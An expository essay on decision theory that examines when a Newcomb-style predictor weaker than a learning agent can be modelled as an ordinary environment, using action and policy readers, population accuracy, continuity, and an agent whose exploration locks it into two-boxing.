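# Predictors weaker than the agent they predict: when prediction can be modelled as an ordinary environment

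## Newcomb's problem, Bayesian agents and what it means for one side to be weaker

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its choices will bring about. Some of its hardest cases involve a predictor, a process that predicts the agent's choice and acts on that prediction before the agent collects its payoff. The predictor might be a person with a questionnaire, a statistical model, or a computer that runs a copy of the agent. It may be as powerful as the agent or weaker, with less computing power, less information or only a noisy signal to go on. The standard theory of learning agents has trouble with a predictor of equal power, but at first appears to have no trouble with a weaker one.

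### The two boxes

The best-known case is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed in print in 1969. In the version in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026), a predictor examines a participant and predicts whether she will take only an opaque box (one-boxing) or both that box and a transparent one (two-boxing). The transparent box visibly holds K = $1,000. The opaque box holds M = $1,000,000 if the predictor predicted one-boxing, and nothing if it predicted two-boxing. The participant starts deliberating only after the predictor has filled the boxes. She has plenty of time but cannot alter the contents.

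| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| She one-boxes | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She two-boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The argument for one-boxing relies on the predictor's accuracy α, the probability that its prediction is right. If α is the same for one-boxers and two-boxers, a one-boxer can expect αM and a two-boxer (1 − α)M + K. At α = 0.9, that is $900,000 against $101,000. One-boxing has the higher expected payoff whenever α exceeds 1/2 + K/(2M), which is 0.5005 with these prizes, so the predictor only has to be slightly better than chance.

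The argument for two-boxing does not depend on the predictor's track record. The opaque box is already either full or empty, and in both cases two-boxing pays K = $1,000 more. If a full box holds M and the agent assigns probability q to its being full, she expects qM from one-boxing and qM + K from two-boxing. The difference is K for every q, so the predictor's accuracy α does not affect the comparison.

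Nozick thought the puzzle needed a predictor that is almost certain to be right, and presumed that everybody would take both boxes if its probability of being right were only 0.6. Neal doubts that everybody would. He thinks taking both boxes is rational against any predictor that could be built today, but not against one that simulates the participant's thoughts almost perfectly. Faced with such a predictor, she could not tell whether she was the real participant or the simulation, and if she was the simulation, her choice would determine what goes into the box. So how a predictor achieves its accuracy can matter as much as how accurate it is.

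Under evidential decision theory, the agent picks the act with the highest expected utility given that it performs that act, so it one-boxes when α exceeds 0.5005. Under causal decision theory, the agent picks the act that would have the highest expected utility if an outside intervention set the act, so it two-boxes at every α. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026) formalises causal decision theory this way. Under updateless decision theory, the agent follows the policy that was best before it took account of what it has since learned. If the prediction tracks the policy, this agent also one-boxes when α exceeds 0.5005.

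Evidential and updateless decision theory lead to different choices in other problems, such as a card game in Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019). Alice draws a card, high or low with equal chance, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice pays p² dollars. If she sees a low card, showing it costs her nothing and hiding it costs her 25 cents, so an evidential Alice shows it. But Bob is good at reasoning about Alice. If she shows low cards, he infers that a hidden card is high, and she pays a dollar whenever she draws a high card. That policy costs 50 cents on average, while never showing a card costs 25 cents, so an updateless Alice keeps the low card hidden.

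### What a Bayesian agent can learn

The participant in Newcomb's problem knows from the start how the predictor works and how accurate it is. An agent that has to find this out needs a class of possible worlds and a rule for learning which one it is in. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) uses the standard set-up. At each step the agent takes an action and receives a percept, made up of an observation and a numerical reward. The history is the record of all actions and percepts so far. A policy gives the probability of each action after each history. An environment gives the probability of each percept after each history and the action just taken.

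That last function does not take the policy as an input. Such an environment, called ordinary below, depends on nothing about the agent except its past and current actions. A predictor that reads the policy itself, like the noisy one in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), makes the environment policy-dependent.

A Bayesian agent starts with a hypothesis class, a set of environments, and gives each of them some prior probability. As percepts come in, it shifts weight towards the environments that made those percepts likely. Its forecast is the weighted average, or Bayesian mixture:

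ξ(e | h, a) = Σ w(ν | h) · ν(e | h, a)

Here h is the history, a the action, e the percept, and w(ν | h) the current weight on environment ν. The agent plans as if ξ were the true environment. A situation is realizable when the true environment is in the class and has positive weight. Game theorists use a related term, grain of truth, for the case where the environment contains other players and each player's prior gives positive probability to what the others actually do.

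Realizability ensures that the agent's forecasts become accurate along the history it actually sees. For any policy, the value that the mixture assigns to the policy converges, with probability one, to the policy's true value on the histories that the policy produces. The guarantee covers only these histories, so an agent that two-boxes every day will learn what two-boxing pays but may go on believing anything about one-boxing.

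Leike and colleagues give an example in which this does lasting harm. Two agents repeatedly play matching pennies, in which the first wins if the coins match and the second wins if they differ. The first repeats the sequence heads, heads, tails, while the second always plays heads and so wins a third of the rounds. The second could win every round by playing the opposite of the first agent's sequence, but both agents' priors put a high probability on zero reward forever after any departure from their present policies. Because neither agent ever departs, they never find out whether this belief is true, even though their forecasts of what they will see are excellent.

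Without realizability, fewer guarantees hold. Demski and Garrabrant point out that, measured by log score, the mixture still never falls behind any hypothesis in the class by more than the negative logarithm of that hypothesis's prior probability. An agent that gives some hypothesis a prior of 1/1024 can do at most 10 bits worse than that hypothesis, however long the sequence. But if every hypothesis in the class is poor, the agent may do poorly too. Its weights can swing between hypotheses forever, and its probabilities need not be calibrated.

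### Predictors of equal power

A predictor as powerful as the agent normally falls outside the agent's hypothesis class because it needs too much computation. To act, the agent has to weigh every hypothesis against the history, average their forecasts, and plan against the average, which takes more computation than any single hypothesis does. A predictor that gets the agent's choice right by redoing this work needs just as much computation, so it cannot be in the class. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the theory of learning agents, said in an interview on the podcast AXRP that the agent is "too big to fit into its own hypothesis space". Enlarging the class does not help, because the computation the agent needs grows with it. The extreme case is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised learner, whose class contains every computable environment and which is itself uncomputable. A predictor as powerful as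 the agent could still be in the class if it had a shortcut for predicting the agent correctly without redoing the agent's work.

Some small classes of policies escape the problem. One example, in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, consists of the policies "cooperate until step t or until the other side defects, then defect forever", one for each t. The best reply to any mixture of these policies is another of them, so two Bayesian players can each have the other in their class. If the class also includes tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best reply is no longer in the class. For two decades nobody had a large class that contained the best replies to mixtures of its own policies.

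A reflective oracle is a device that answers questions about programs which may themselves consult the oracle. Given a program, an input and a number p, it answers 1 if the program outputs 1 with probability greater than p and 0 if the probability is less than p. If the probability is exactly p, it may answer at random, which avoids a paradox. For example, a program could ask the oracle whether it is more likely to output 1 or 0, then output whichever the oracle calls less likely. Any definite answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers by a fair coin flip, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, and in that case the oracle is allowed to answer at random.

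Leike and colleagues considered the class of all environments that a program with access to such an oracle can compute. They proved that the Bayesian mixture over this class is in the class, and that the best policy against the mixture is also computable with the oracle. An environment can therefore contain other Bayesian agents "of equal power" and still be one of the agent's hypotheses. They also showed that one reflective oracle is limit-computable, which means that an ordinary program can produce a series of guesses that settles on the right answers, though nobody can tell in general when it has settled.

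Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024) strengthened this result in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. Two of them had written the earlier paper, which they judged had not fully stated or proved a solution to the original game-theoretic problem. They show that Bayesian players in a known repeated game come to play approximately as in a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing strategy alone. When the players do not know the game, the result requires them to use Thompson sampling, which means repeatedly drawing a hypothesis at random according to its current weight and acting on it for a while. The whole construction is limit-computable.

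This makes mutual forecasting consistent, provided that all players consult the same oracle, a condition that Wyeth and colleagues themselves find hard to justify for real agents. They also prove that the environment each player faces depends on the other players' strategies and not on the player's own, so the environment remains ordinary. A Newcomb predictor that is one of those other players therefore counts as a fixed process. The agent may forecast it perfectly, but holds the prediction fixed when comparing policies. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, change this by having agents predict their own actions along with their percepts. An agent's choice then becomes evidence about similar agents, and two identical copies can cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma where they would defect under causal reasoning.

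### Four ways to be weaker

Calling a predictor "weaker" can mean at least four things, and they do not always go together.

The predictor may have less running time than the agent. It then cannot finish simulating the agent and has to guess from a partial run or a faster model.

A weaker predictor may have a shorter proof budget, which limits the length of the proofs it can search through. This differs from a limit on running time because a short proof can establish the result of a long computation. Suppose an agent does a trillion steps of arithmetic, discards the result and takes one box. Simulating it takes a trillion steps, but proving what it does takes a few lines. Other conclusions have only long proofs, which a predictor with a small budget can't find. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that can take $5 or $10. It looks for a proof that taking the $5 pays more, and takes the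 $10 if it finds none in the time allowed. With a short search it finds none. With a long enough search it proves that taking the $10 would pay nothing, and takes the $5. (The proof is valid because the agent never takes the $10, so in formal logic any claim about what would follow from taking it is true.) A predictor with a smaller budget than this agent's could miss the proof on which the agent acts.

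Weaker axioms are a different handicap, since more searching cannot make up for them. Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for whole numbers, cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent, while a theory that adds this consistency as an axiom proves it in one line. Even weak axioms can verify what a particular program outputs, if the program halts and the proof is allowed to be as long as the run. But they can fail to prove general claims, such as that an agent will never act on a false theorem, and a predictor may need such claims if it cannot follow the run step by step.

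Finally, the predictor may have a coarser view of the agent. Neal discusses a story in which an oracle named Cassandra asks a contestant one question, whether she is a graduate student in philosophy, and leaves the opaque box empty because of her answer. Cassandra is right 99 per cent of the time. But the contestant knows what the question was and that philosophy students overwhelmingly take both boxes, so she can work out before she chooses that the box is empty. Neal concludes that she no longer faces Newcomb's problem. To restore it, he changes only what the contestant knows. She is now new to the department, has not heard what her fellow students think, and regards herself as typical of them. Her own inclination is therefore evidence of theirs, and so of what Cassandra predicted.

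An agent can be stronger than its predictor in one of these respects and weaker in another. It might have time to run the predictor's whole program but lack the interview notes that the program takes as input. A slow predictor with strong axioms might prove in a page what a fast agent needs a year to compute about itself. Weakness in any of these senses doesn't imply a low α, since a crude predictor can be right every time about an agent that always does the same simple thing. The agent simulates predictor problem is an extreme case of one such imbalance, in which the agent can compute the prediction in full and the predictor reasons about the agent only at a high level.

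The argument about compute may not apply to a weaker predictor, which may need little enough compute to be in the agent's hypothesis class. Is it then an ordinary environment, which the agent can learn like any other? If so, does the agent end up with more money?

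## When a noisy predictor is an ordinary stochastic process

An agent can treat some noisy predictors as random processes and learn their error rates as it would learn the bias of a coin. This works when the predictor's output would not have changed if the agent had taken the same action under another policy. It fails for other predictors, even if they are wrong equally often.

### The formal test

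Let P(e | h, a; π) be the probability of percept e after history h and action a when the agent follows policy π. The environment is ordinary if

P(e | h, a; π) = P(e | h, a; π′)

for every percept, history and action, and for any two policies π and π′. If the equation fails anywhere, the environment is policy-dependent. Some of the policies to compare never take action a, so a full description of the environment must also specify what would happen if an agent with such a policy took a anyway.

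In Newcomb's problem the percept is the payoff, which the agent receives after choosing. The environment's probabilities specify only how often each payoff follows each action, not when the predictor filled the box. An ordinary environment can therefore include a predictor whose output matches the agent's later action nine times in ten, without any backward causation.

*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes the ordinary arrangement as one in which the agent and environment are separate, and the environment receives only actions from the agent. In the paper's alternative, the environment has a hidden state containing information about the agent that the agent itself lacks. This state can influence both the action and the percept, so the two can be correlated beyond what the action causes.

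To turn this into an ordinary environment, a modeller has to choose one distribution of percepts for each action. It could be P(e | a), the distribution among the cases in which the agent takes a, or P(e | do(a)), the distribution that would result if an outside intervention set the action to a. At α = 0.9, a one-boxer finds a full box with probability 0.9 under P(e | a). Under P(e | do(a)), the probability of a full box is the same for both actions, and equals the overall probability that the predictor expected one-boxing. Everitt and colleagues point out that maximising expected utility with P(e | a) gives evidential decision theory, and with P(e | do(a)) causal decision theory. Both distributions define ordinary environments, but a reward-maximising agent will one-box in the first and two-box in the second. The modeller's choice of distribution therefore determines which theory the agent's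 behaviour matches before the agent starts to plan.

### Reading the history or the action

A history reader bases its output on the agent's past choices. It might fill the opaque box with a probability equal to the share of past rounds in which the agent one-boxed. After seven one-boxing rounds out of ten, the box is full with probability 0.7. This holds whichever policy led to those seven rounds and whatever the agent does next, so the environment passes the test. The agent's choice affects the box in later rounds but not in the current one. In a one-off problem there are no past rounds, so a history reader must use a fixed probability that is the same for both actions.

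An action reader's output matches the agent's actual action with a fixed probability α. The opaque box is therefore full with probability α after one-boxing and 1 − α after two-boxing. Neither probability depends on the policy, so this environment is ordinary too. The average payoffs are the ones in the argument for one-boxing, so one-boxing does better if (2α − 1)M > K, which with the standard prizes means α > 0.5005. At α = 0.51, one-boxing pays $19,000 more on average ($510,000 against $491,000). If M were only ten times K, α would have to exceed 0.55.

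An agent that doesn't know α can learn it from experience. Suppose it initially gives equal probability to α = 0.5 and α = 0.9. If the first ten predictions are correct, the probability of α = 0.9 rises to about 0.997. The agent's choices in those ten rounds don't affect this result, because α is the same for both actions. So an agent that has only ever two-boxed still learns what one-boxing would pay, provided it is sure that the predictor is an action reader with the same error rate for both actions.

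To include predictors that respond to the policy itself, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, extend the usual model of reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process. In a Markov decision process, the current state and action fix the probabilities of the next state and the reward. A Newcomblike decision process consists of

- a finite set of states S and a finite set of actions A,
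- a transition function T, which gives the probabilities of the next state from the current state, the action and the policy,
- a reward function R, which gives the probabilities of each reward (within fixed bounds) from the current state, the action, the next state and the policy, and
- a discount factor γ, at least 0 and less than 1, which reduces the weight of later rewards.

A Markov decision process is the special case in which neither T nor R depends on the policy.

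Bell and colleagues motivate the definition with self-driving cars. Suppose that in a trial, a car chooses at random each day between careful and aggressive driving, and other drivers can't tell which it has chosen. The trial might favour careful driving, because accidents fall by more than travel times rise. Once a whole fleet always drives carefully, other drivers learn that these cars rarely take risks and start to cut in front of them. Careful driving is now slower than in the trial, and some of its safety benefit disappears. The car takes the same action in both situations, but other drivers respond to its policy, which has changed.

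Their version of Newcomb's problem has a single state. If the agent one-boxes with probability p, one-boxing pays 10 with probability p and otherwise nothing. Two-boxing pays 15 with probability p and otherwise 5. For any given p, two-boxing pays 5 more than one-boxing. But the policy earns 5 + 5p on average, which is highest when the agent always one-boxes.

In a footnote, Bell and colleagues note that most versions of Newcomb's problem don't need this extra formalism. If the predictor predicts the action itself with a fixed accuracy, and the agent cannot randomise in a way the environment can't predict, the problem is a regular Markov decision process with one state and two actions. This is the same case as the action reader.

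The condition about randomising is essential. Suppose the agent decides by flipping a coin after the predictor has filled the boxes, and nobody can foresee how it lands. The coin is independent of the boxes' contents, so if the opaque box is full with probability f, the prediction is right with probability f when the agent one-boxes and 1 − f when it two-boxes. Both can equal α only if α is 0.5, so no predictor can be an accurate action reader for such an agent.

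A population of such agents can still make a predictor look like an action reader. In an example by Neal, half the participants one-box with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2. A predictor that can tell the halves apart predicts one-boxing for the first half and two-boxing for the second, and is correct for 80 per cent of those who one-box and 80 per cent of those who two-box. But a participant who has settled on one-boxing with probability 0.8 can infer that her box is full, so for her the prediction is certain to be right if she one-boxes and wrong if she two-boxes. Nozick avoided this problem by stipulating that the predictor leaves the box empty for anyone who randomises. Neal finds the rule unmotivated and compares it to leaving the box empty for anyone whose deliberations involve logarithms.

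### Reading the policy

A policy reader responds to the probability p with which the agent one-boxes. An imperfect one might draw an action from the agent's policy, independently of the agent's own draw, and reverse the result with probability 1 − α. It then predicts one-boxing with probability

f(p) = αp + (1 − α)(1 − p) = (2α − 1)p + (1 − α).

At α = 1 it predicts one-boxing exactly as often as the agent one-boxes. At α = 0.5 its prediction is a fair coin flip and does not depend on p. For any other α the chance of a full box varies with p after the same action, so the environment is policy-dependent. On average the policy earns

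V(p) = f(p)M + (1 − p)K = (1 − α)M + K + p[(2α − 1)M − K].

If (2α − 1)M exceeds K, this rises with p and the agent does best to one-box for certain. Otherwise it does best to two-box for certain, or is indifferent if the two sides are equal. The threshold is therefore 0.5005, just as for the action reader. But for any fixed policy the box is full with the same probability f(p) after either action, so two-boxing always pays K more than one-boxing. At α = 0.9, the average payoffs are:

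| One-boxing probability p | Action reader: one-boxing / two-boxing | Policy reader: one-boxing / two-boxing | Whole policy, with either reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $900,000 / $101,000 | $900,000 / $901,000 | $900,000 |
| 0.5 | $900,000 / $101,000 | $500,000 / $501,000 | $500,500 |
| 0 | $900,000 / $101,000 | $100,000 / $101,000 | $101,000 |

An agent that compares whole policies does equally well against both readers. An agent that compares actions while holding its policy fixed one-boxes against the action reader and two-boxes against the policy reader. (If a policy's own actions are best by this second comparison, the policy is ratifiable.)

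For a policy reader, α equals the predictor's accuracy only if the agent never randomises. At p = 0.5 the prediction is right half the time, however high α is. Neal mentions a version by Scott Aaronson in which the predictor fills the box with probability p, which is the policy reader with α = 1. Evidential decision theory recommends p = 1 and causal decision theory recommends p = 0, so the two theories still disagree, as in Newcomb's problem, even though the predictor's accuracy can be as low as one half.

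MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, draw the same distinction in causal diagrams. They give the agent's decision and its decision rule separate nodes, and the prediction depends on the rule. Intervening on the decision therefore leaves the prediction unchanged, while intervening on the rule changes both the decision and the prediction.

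They also describe how to estimate each effect by experiment, and the two experiments together are a practical version of the formal test. In one, an outsider assigns actions to agents at random, in a way the predictor could not have foreseen. In the other, the outsider assigns decision rules. Suppose a policy reader with α = 0.9 examines a group of committed one-boxers, and an outsider then makes half of them take both boxes. Those who take both average $901,000 and the rest $900,000, so two-boxing looks better by $1,000. If the outsider instead assigns the rules before the predictor examines anyone, the one-boxers average $900,000 and the two-boxers $101,000. In an ordinary environment, both experiments would give the same answer. So an observer can tell from agents and their payoffs that an environment is policy-dependent, but only if someone varies the rules as well as the actions.

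The experiments in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* include a policy reader with this formula for f(p). The opaque box can hold $10 and the transparent box holds $1, so the threshold accuracy is α = 0.55. The agent calculates the expected payoff of each policy in a finite list, picks the best and draws its action from that policy. Over 1,000 episodes at each accuracy, the agent two-boxed below the threshold and one-boxed above it, and earned the highest average payoff available. At 0.55, every policy has an expected payoff of $5.50.

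The agent did not learn any of this. Its model of the world already contained the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, and the researchers note that "there is nothing to be learned". The result also depends little on what distinguishes infra-Bayesian agents, which keep a set of hypotheses without averaging over them and choose the policy with the best worst case. With a single, fully known hypothesis, this rule reduces to maximising expected payoff, so any agent that maximised V(p) would have produced the same results. The experiment confirms that evaluating policies is enough to solve the problem when the agent knows how the predictor responds to them, but it doesn't show how an agent could learn how the predictor responds.

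Every Markov decision process has a best policy that doesn't randomise, but in some Newcomblike decision processes, where the environment depends on the agent's policy, every best policy randomises. In Bell and colleagues' example, Death in Damascus, an agent must stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death has already gone to the city where he predicts the agent will be. Suppose surviving is worth 10, dying is worth 0, and Death chooses each city with the probability that the agent does. If the agent flees with probability q, it survives with probability 2q(1 − q), so the best policy is q = 0.5. If dying in Aleppo is worth 5 instead of 0, the policy earns 20q − 15q² on average, which is highest at q = 2/3. Against an action reader, randomising would not help, because each action would have a fixed payoff.

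### A prediction that the agent sees first

An action reader can be an ordinary environment only because the agent acts before it sees the prediction or the money. If both boxes are transparent, the agent sees whether the million is there before it chooses. In an ordinary environment, the probability of that percept cannot depend on an action the agent has yet to take.

The chance of seeing a full box can depend on the agent's policy. In the version that MacDermott and colleagues use, the predictor fills the second box if and only if it predicts that the agent would one-box on seeing it full. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, an agent that always takes both boxes finds the second box full only 1 per cent of the time and earns $11,000 on average. An agent that takes only the second box when it is full, and takes the $1,000 when it is empty, earns $990,010 on average. Both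 agents start with the same empty history, but their chances of seeing a full box are 0.01 and 0.99, so the environment fails the test even though neither agent randomises.

In this setting, a predictor of the agent's action cannot have the same fixed accuracy for every agent. Suppose the predictor fills the box if and only if it expects the agent to one-box, whatever the agent sees. An agent could then one-box if and only if the million is absent. If the predictor expects one-boxing, the box is full and the agent takes both, and if it expects two-boxing, the box is empty and the agent takes one. The prediction is always wrong, so we cannot stipulate 99 per cent accuracy for all agents. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that an accurate prediction should depend on the agent's decision rule rather than its decision. Any accuracy is then consistent with any rule.

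### Where the errors come from

A quoted accuracy of 90 per cent isn't enough to work out what would happen if the agent changed its policy, because that depends on why the predictor is wrong in the other 10 per cent of cases.

The simplest source of error is a fault unrelated to the agent. Suppose the predictor reads the agent correctly, but a bad connection to the machine that fills the box reverses the result with probability 1 − α. An action reader with this fault is still an ordinary environment, with the same α for every policy, while a policy reader is still policy-dependent. The fault multiplies the influence of p on the prediction by 2α − 1, so that influence disappears only when α is 0.5 and the predictor is useless.

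A predictor with little computing power is unlikely to make errors of this kind. It might be able to follow a short deliberation to the end but have to guess the outcome of a long one. Suppose it is right 99 per cent of the time about agents that decide quickly and 50 per cent of the time about agents that deliberate for long. An agent that always one-boxes then averages $990,000 if it decides quickly and $500,000 if it deliberates for long. Whether the environment counts as ordinary depends on what the policy includes. If a policy is only a rule from histories to actions, the fast and slow agents have the same policy, and the predictor's accuracy depends on something about the agent that the policy leaves out.

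Noise can also come from the agent's own randomness, and then it matters whether the predictor has access to the same random source. Neal imagines a participant who takes one box if the digits of her phone number add up to an even number. Before she adds them up, the result is effectively random to her, but a predictor that knows her method and her phone number can work out her choice exactly. Computer programs often randomise in a similar way, by computing a sequence of numbers from a starting value called the seed. A predictor that has both the program and the seed can reproduce the program's choice. If it has only the program, it can only work out the probabilities or draw its own sample.

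Suppose a predictor uses the agent's own random draw with probability s, otherwise draws independently from the agent's policy, and has no other source of error. The chance of a full box is then s + (1 − s)p after one-boxing and (1 − s)p after two-boxing. At s = 1 the predictor is a perfect action reader, even for an agent that randomises, and at s = 0 it is a perfect policy reader. For s between 0 and 1, both chances depend on p, so the environment is policy-dependent. The policy's average payoff is pM + (1 − p)K for every s, so always one-boxing is the best policy. Under any fixed policy, however, one-boxing pays sM − K more than two-boxing. With the standard prizes, one-boxing is therefore the better action as well as the better policy if the predictor shares the agent's draw in more than one round in a thousand on average.

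Shared randomness can also produce accuracy that disappears when the policy changes. Suppose a predictor and a group of contestants all see the same coin flip. The contestants one-box on heads and two-box on tails, and the predictor fills the box on heads, so it is always right. A new contestant who always one-boxes finds the box full half the time, so the predictor is right about her half the time. If she instead one-boxed on tails and two-boxed on heads, it would always be wrong. In a model that leaves out the coin, the chance of a full box after one-boxing is 1 for the original contestants and 0.5 for the newcomer, so the test fails. If the history includes the coin, the environment is ordinary, because the box is full after heads and empty after tails whatever the contestant does.

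### Accuracy in a population

Predictors that work from general traits raise the most practical difficulty, since their accuracy describes a population and may not apply to a particular agent. Neal gives an example in which 80 per cent of people belong to a category where 5 per cent one-box, and the other 20 per cent to a category where 55 per cent do. A predictor that assigns two-boxing to everyone in the larger category and one-boxing to everyone in the smaller is right about 73 per cent of one-boxers and 89 per cent of two-boxers. To be equally accurate about both groups, it has to randomise. It does best by predicting one-boxing for everyone in the smaller category and for a randomly chosen 13.9 per cent of the larger one, which makes it right about 77 per cent of the time for each group.

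An action reader with α = 0.77 would pay a one-boxer $770,000 and a two-boxer $231,000 on average, and the averages in Neal's population would be the same. But someone in the larger category has a full box with probability 0.139 whatever she does, so one-boxing pays her $139,000 on average and two-boxing $140,000. In the smaller category the box is always full, so one-boxing pays $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,001,000. A one-boxer is more likely than a two-boxer to belong to the smaller category, so her choice is evidence about whether the box is full, but only while she doesn't know her category.

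For an agent whose category is fixed, this predictor is an ordinary environment, because its output is the same under every policy. It is a different environment from the action reader with α = 0.77, so a modeller who used the population's frequencies to calculate the payoffs of this agent's actions would choose the wrong one. Everitt and colleagues describe a similar case without a predictor, the toxoplasmosis problem, in which a parasite makes its hosts fond of cats and also causes them discomfort. People who pet kittens are more often infected, but deciding to stop petting them does not cure the infection.

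Sjölander measures this distinction by Δ, the increase in the probability of a two-boxing prediction when an intervention switches agents from evidential decision theory, which one-boxes, to causal decision theory, which two-boxes. If the predictor reads only background traits such as age and education, Δ is 0, and causal decision theory earns more whatever the accuracy in the population. If the predictor detects something that the agent's way of deciding affects, such as eye movements or neural activity, Δ can be positive. Evidential agents earn more once Δ exceeds K/M, or 0.001 with the standard prizes. For an action or policy reader with an independent fault, Δ is 2α − 1, which again gives the threshold of 0.5005. An agent therefore has no reason to switch its policy to one-boxing when facing a trait reader with 99 per cent accuracy, but would gain $19,000 on average by switching when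 facing a policy reader with 51 per cent accuracy.

Overall accuracy can also mislead for a reason that Isaac Levi pointed out and Neal discusses. If 99 per cent of participants two-box, a predictor that always predicts two-boxing is right 99 per cent of the time but wrong about every one-boxer. The average payoffs depend on the accuracy for each action separately. If the prediction is right with probability α₁ for one-boxers and α₂ for two-boxers, one-boxing has the higher average payoff when (α₁ + α₂ − 1)M > K. For Levi's kind of predictor, α₁ is 0 and α₂ is 1, so the left-hand side is 0 and one-boxing has the lower average payoff.

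People may accept an advertised accuracy without knowing where it comes from. In an experiment by Shafir and Tversky (1992) that Neal examines, 40 participants answered several dozen questions about prisoner's dilemmas and then faced a Newcomb problem. One box held 20 points and the other might hold 250. The instructions claimed that a computer program had predicted each participant's preference from the earlier answers, but no such program existed. The instructions also claimed that 92 per cent of those who took only the uncertain box had found 250 points in it, against 17 per cent of those who took both. On those figures, one-boxing is worth 230 points on average and two-boxing 62.5. Of the participants, 65 per cent one-boxed.

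Shafir and Tversky found afterwards that a simple rule based on participants' earlier answers would have correctly predicted 70 per cent of one-boxers and 71 per cent of two-boxers. Neal suspects that these figures are too high, because they chose the rule using the same 40 people they tested it on. Even if the figures are right, the rule uses only answers given before a participant faces the boxes. She can no longer change its prediction when she chooses, so its accuracy doesn't measure what she would gain by changing her mind.

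Neal also notes that a predictor's accuracy can depend on what people believe about it. To set up the problem honestly, the predictor has to announce an accuracy, observe how people choose once they believe it, and check that it can achieve that accuracy on those choices. People who hear 0.7 might choose in ways it can predict with at most 0.65 accuracy, people who hear 0.65 might bring it down to 0.6, and so on down to 0.5. Neal expects that the predictor could announce and achieve some accuracy above 0.5005, but he regards this as an empirical question.

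### Coarse predictors and the need for continuity

A coarse policy reader may be unable to tell similar policies apart. Suppose it fills the box if the agent's probability p of one-boxing is at least 0.5 and leaves it empty otherwise. An agent that always one-boxes gets $1,000,000. An agent that one-boxes with probability 0.5 also has a full box, and half the time it takes the extra $1,000 as well, so it averages $1,000,500. This is the best possible policy, because a higher p gives up some of the extra money and a lower p leaves the box empty. At p = 0.49 the agent averages $510.

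Now suppose the predictor fills the box only if p is strictly greater than 0.5. At p = 0.51 the agent averages $1,000,490, and at p = 0.501 it averages $1,000,499. The average keeps rising as p falls toward 0.5, but at exactly 0.5 the box is empty and the agent averages $500, so no policy is best. An agent that picks from a finite list of policies, like the one in the infra-Bayesian experiment, will always find a best policy on the list, but which one depends on how finely the list divides the probabilities.

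Bell and colleagues show that this cannot happen if the transition and reward functions are continuous, meaning that small enough changes in the policy produce arbitrarily small changes in the probabilities of the next state and the reward. The expected reward is then a continuous function of the policy, and since the set of policies is closed and bounded, some policy maximises it. Such processes also always have a ratifiable policy, which discontinuous ones may lack.

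They think many realistic predictors respond continuously to the agent's policy. Even a predictor with the agent's source code may be unable to extract the exact probabilities of the agent's actions. It can always run the code several times and count how often the agent one-boxes, and the chance of any particular count changes smoothly with p, the agent's probability of one-boxing. For example, suppose the predictor draws n independent samples from the agent's policy, for some odd n, and fills the box if most of them one-box. With one sample, it is the perfect policy reader described above. With three, it fills the box with probability 3p² − 2p³.

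Sjölander derives the condition for the best randomised policy against a smooth predictor. If the best policy is strictly between always one-boxing and always two-boxing, the slope of the predictor's response at that policy equals K/M. There, the gain from taking the transparent box slightly more often offsets the loss from a slightly lower chance of a full box. With three samples, the best probability of one-boxing, p, is about 0.9998, and the agent gains about eight cents over always one-boxing. With 101 samples, the best p is about 0.70, and the gain is about $287. As the number of samples grows, the best policy approaches p = 0.5 and its payoff approaches $1,000,500, but a best policy exists for any finite number of samples.

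A continuous response can still be very steep. With one sample, a change of 0.01 in p changes the chance of a full box by one percentage point, which is worth $10,000. With 101 samples, it can change that chance by about eight percentage points. With a sharp threshold, an arbitrarily small change can cost the agent the whole million. If the slope has a known upper limit, an agent that has tried one policy can bound the payoffs of nearby policies. Without such a limit, it may be unable to tell that a policy very close to its own would have left the box empty.

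## What is lost when the predictor is treated as exogenous

An agent treats a predictor as exogenous if it models the prediction as unaffected by, and uncorrelated with, how the agent decides. In Newcomb's problem, such an agent can learn how often the opaque box is full, but it assumes that its own way of choosing has nothing to do with whether the box is full. It can reach this view from sound evidence, confirm it repeatedly, and still earn only a thousandth of what it could have earned.

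### Correct forecasts and an empty box

Suppose an agent faces Newcomb's problem every day. It has a standing rule, either one-boxing or two-boxing, but on about one day in a hundred, picked at random, it explores by doing the opposite. Each morning the predictor reads the rule and fills the opaque box if the rule is one-boxing. It cannot foresee which days are exploratory. The agent knows none of this, and gives equal prior probability to three hypotheses:

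- the box is always full,
- the box is always empty, and
- the contents match the act, so the box is full if the agent takes one box and empty if it takes both.

The agent starts with two-boxing as its rule and reconsiders after a trial of 1,000 days. Because the rule is two-boxing, the opaque box is empty every day. The first ordinary day rules out "always full". The other two hypotheses both imply an empty box after two-boxing, so ordinary days cannot separate them. On the first exploratory day the agent takes only the opaque box and finds it empty, which rules out "the contents match the act" and leaves only "always empty".

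From then on the agent's forecasts are never wrong. It expects $1,000 from two-boxing and nothing from one-boxing, and every hundred days or so it tests one-boxing and gets nothing, as forecast. So it keeps its rule and earns $1,000 on each ordinary day, while an agent whose rule was to one-box would earn $1,000,000.

The two players of matching pennies described earlier did badly because they never tested their beliefs about what would happen if they departed from their policies. This agent does test its beliefs, and it does badly because of the tests. Without exploration, it would have ended the trial assigning probability one half to each of "always empty" and "the contents match the act". It would then have expected $500,000 from one-boxing and changed its rule, and the predictor would have filled the box.

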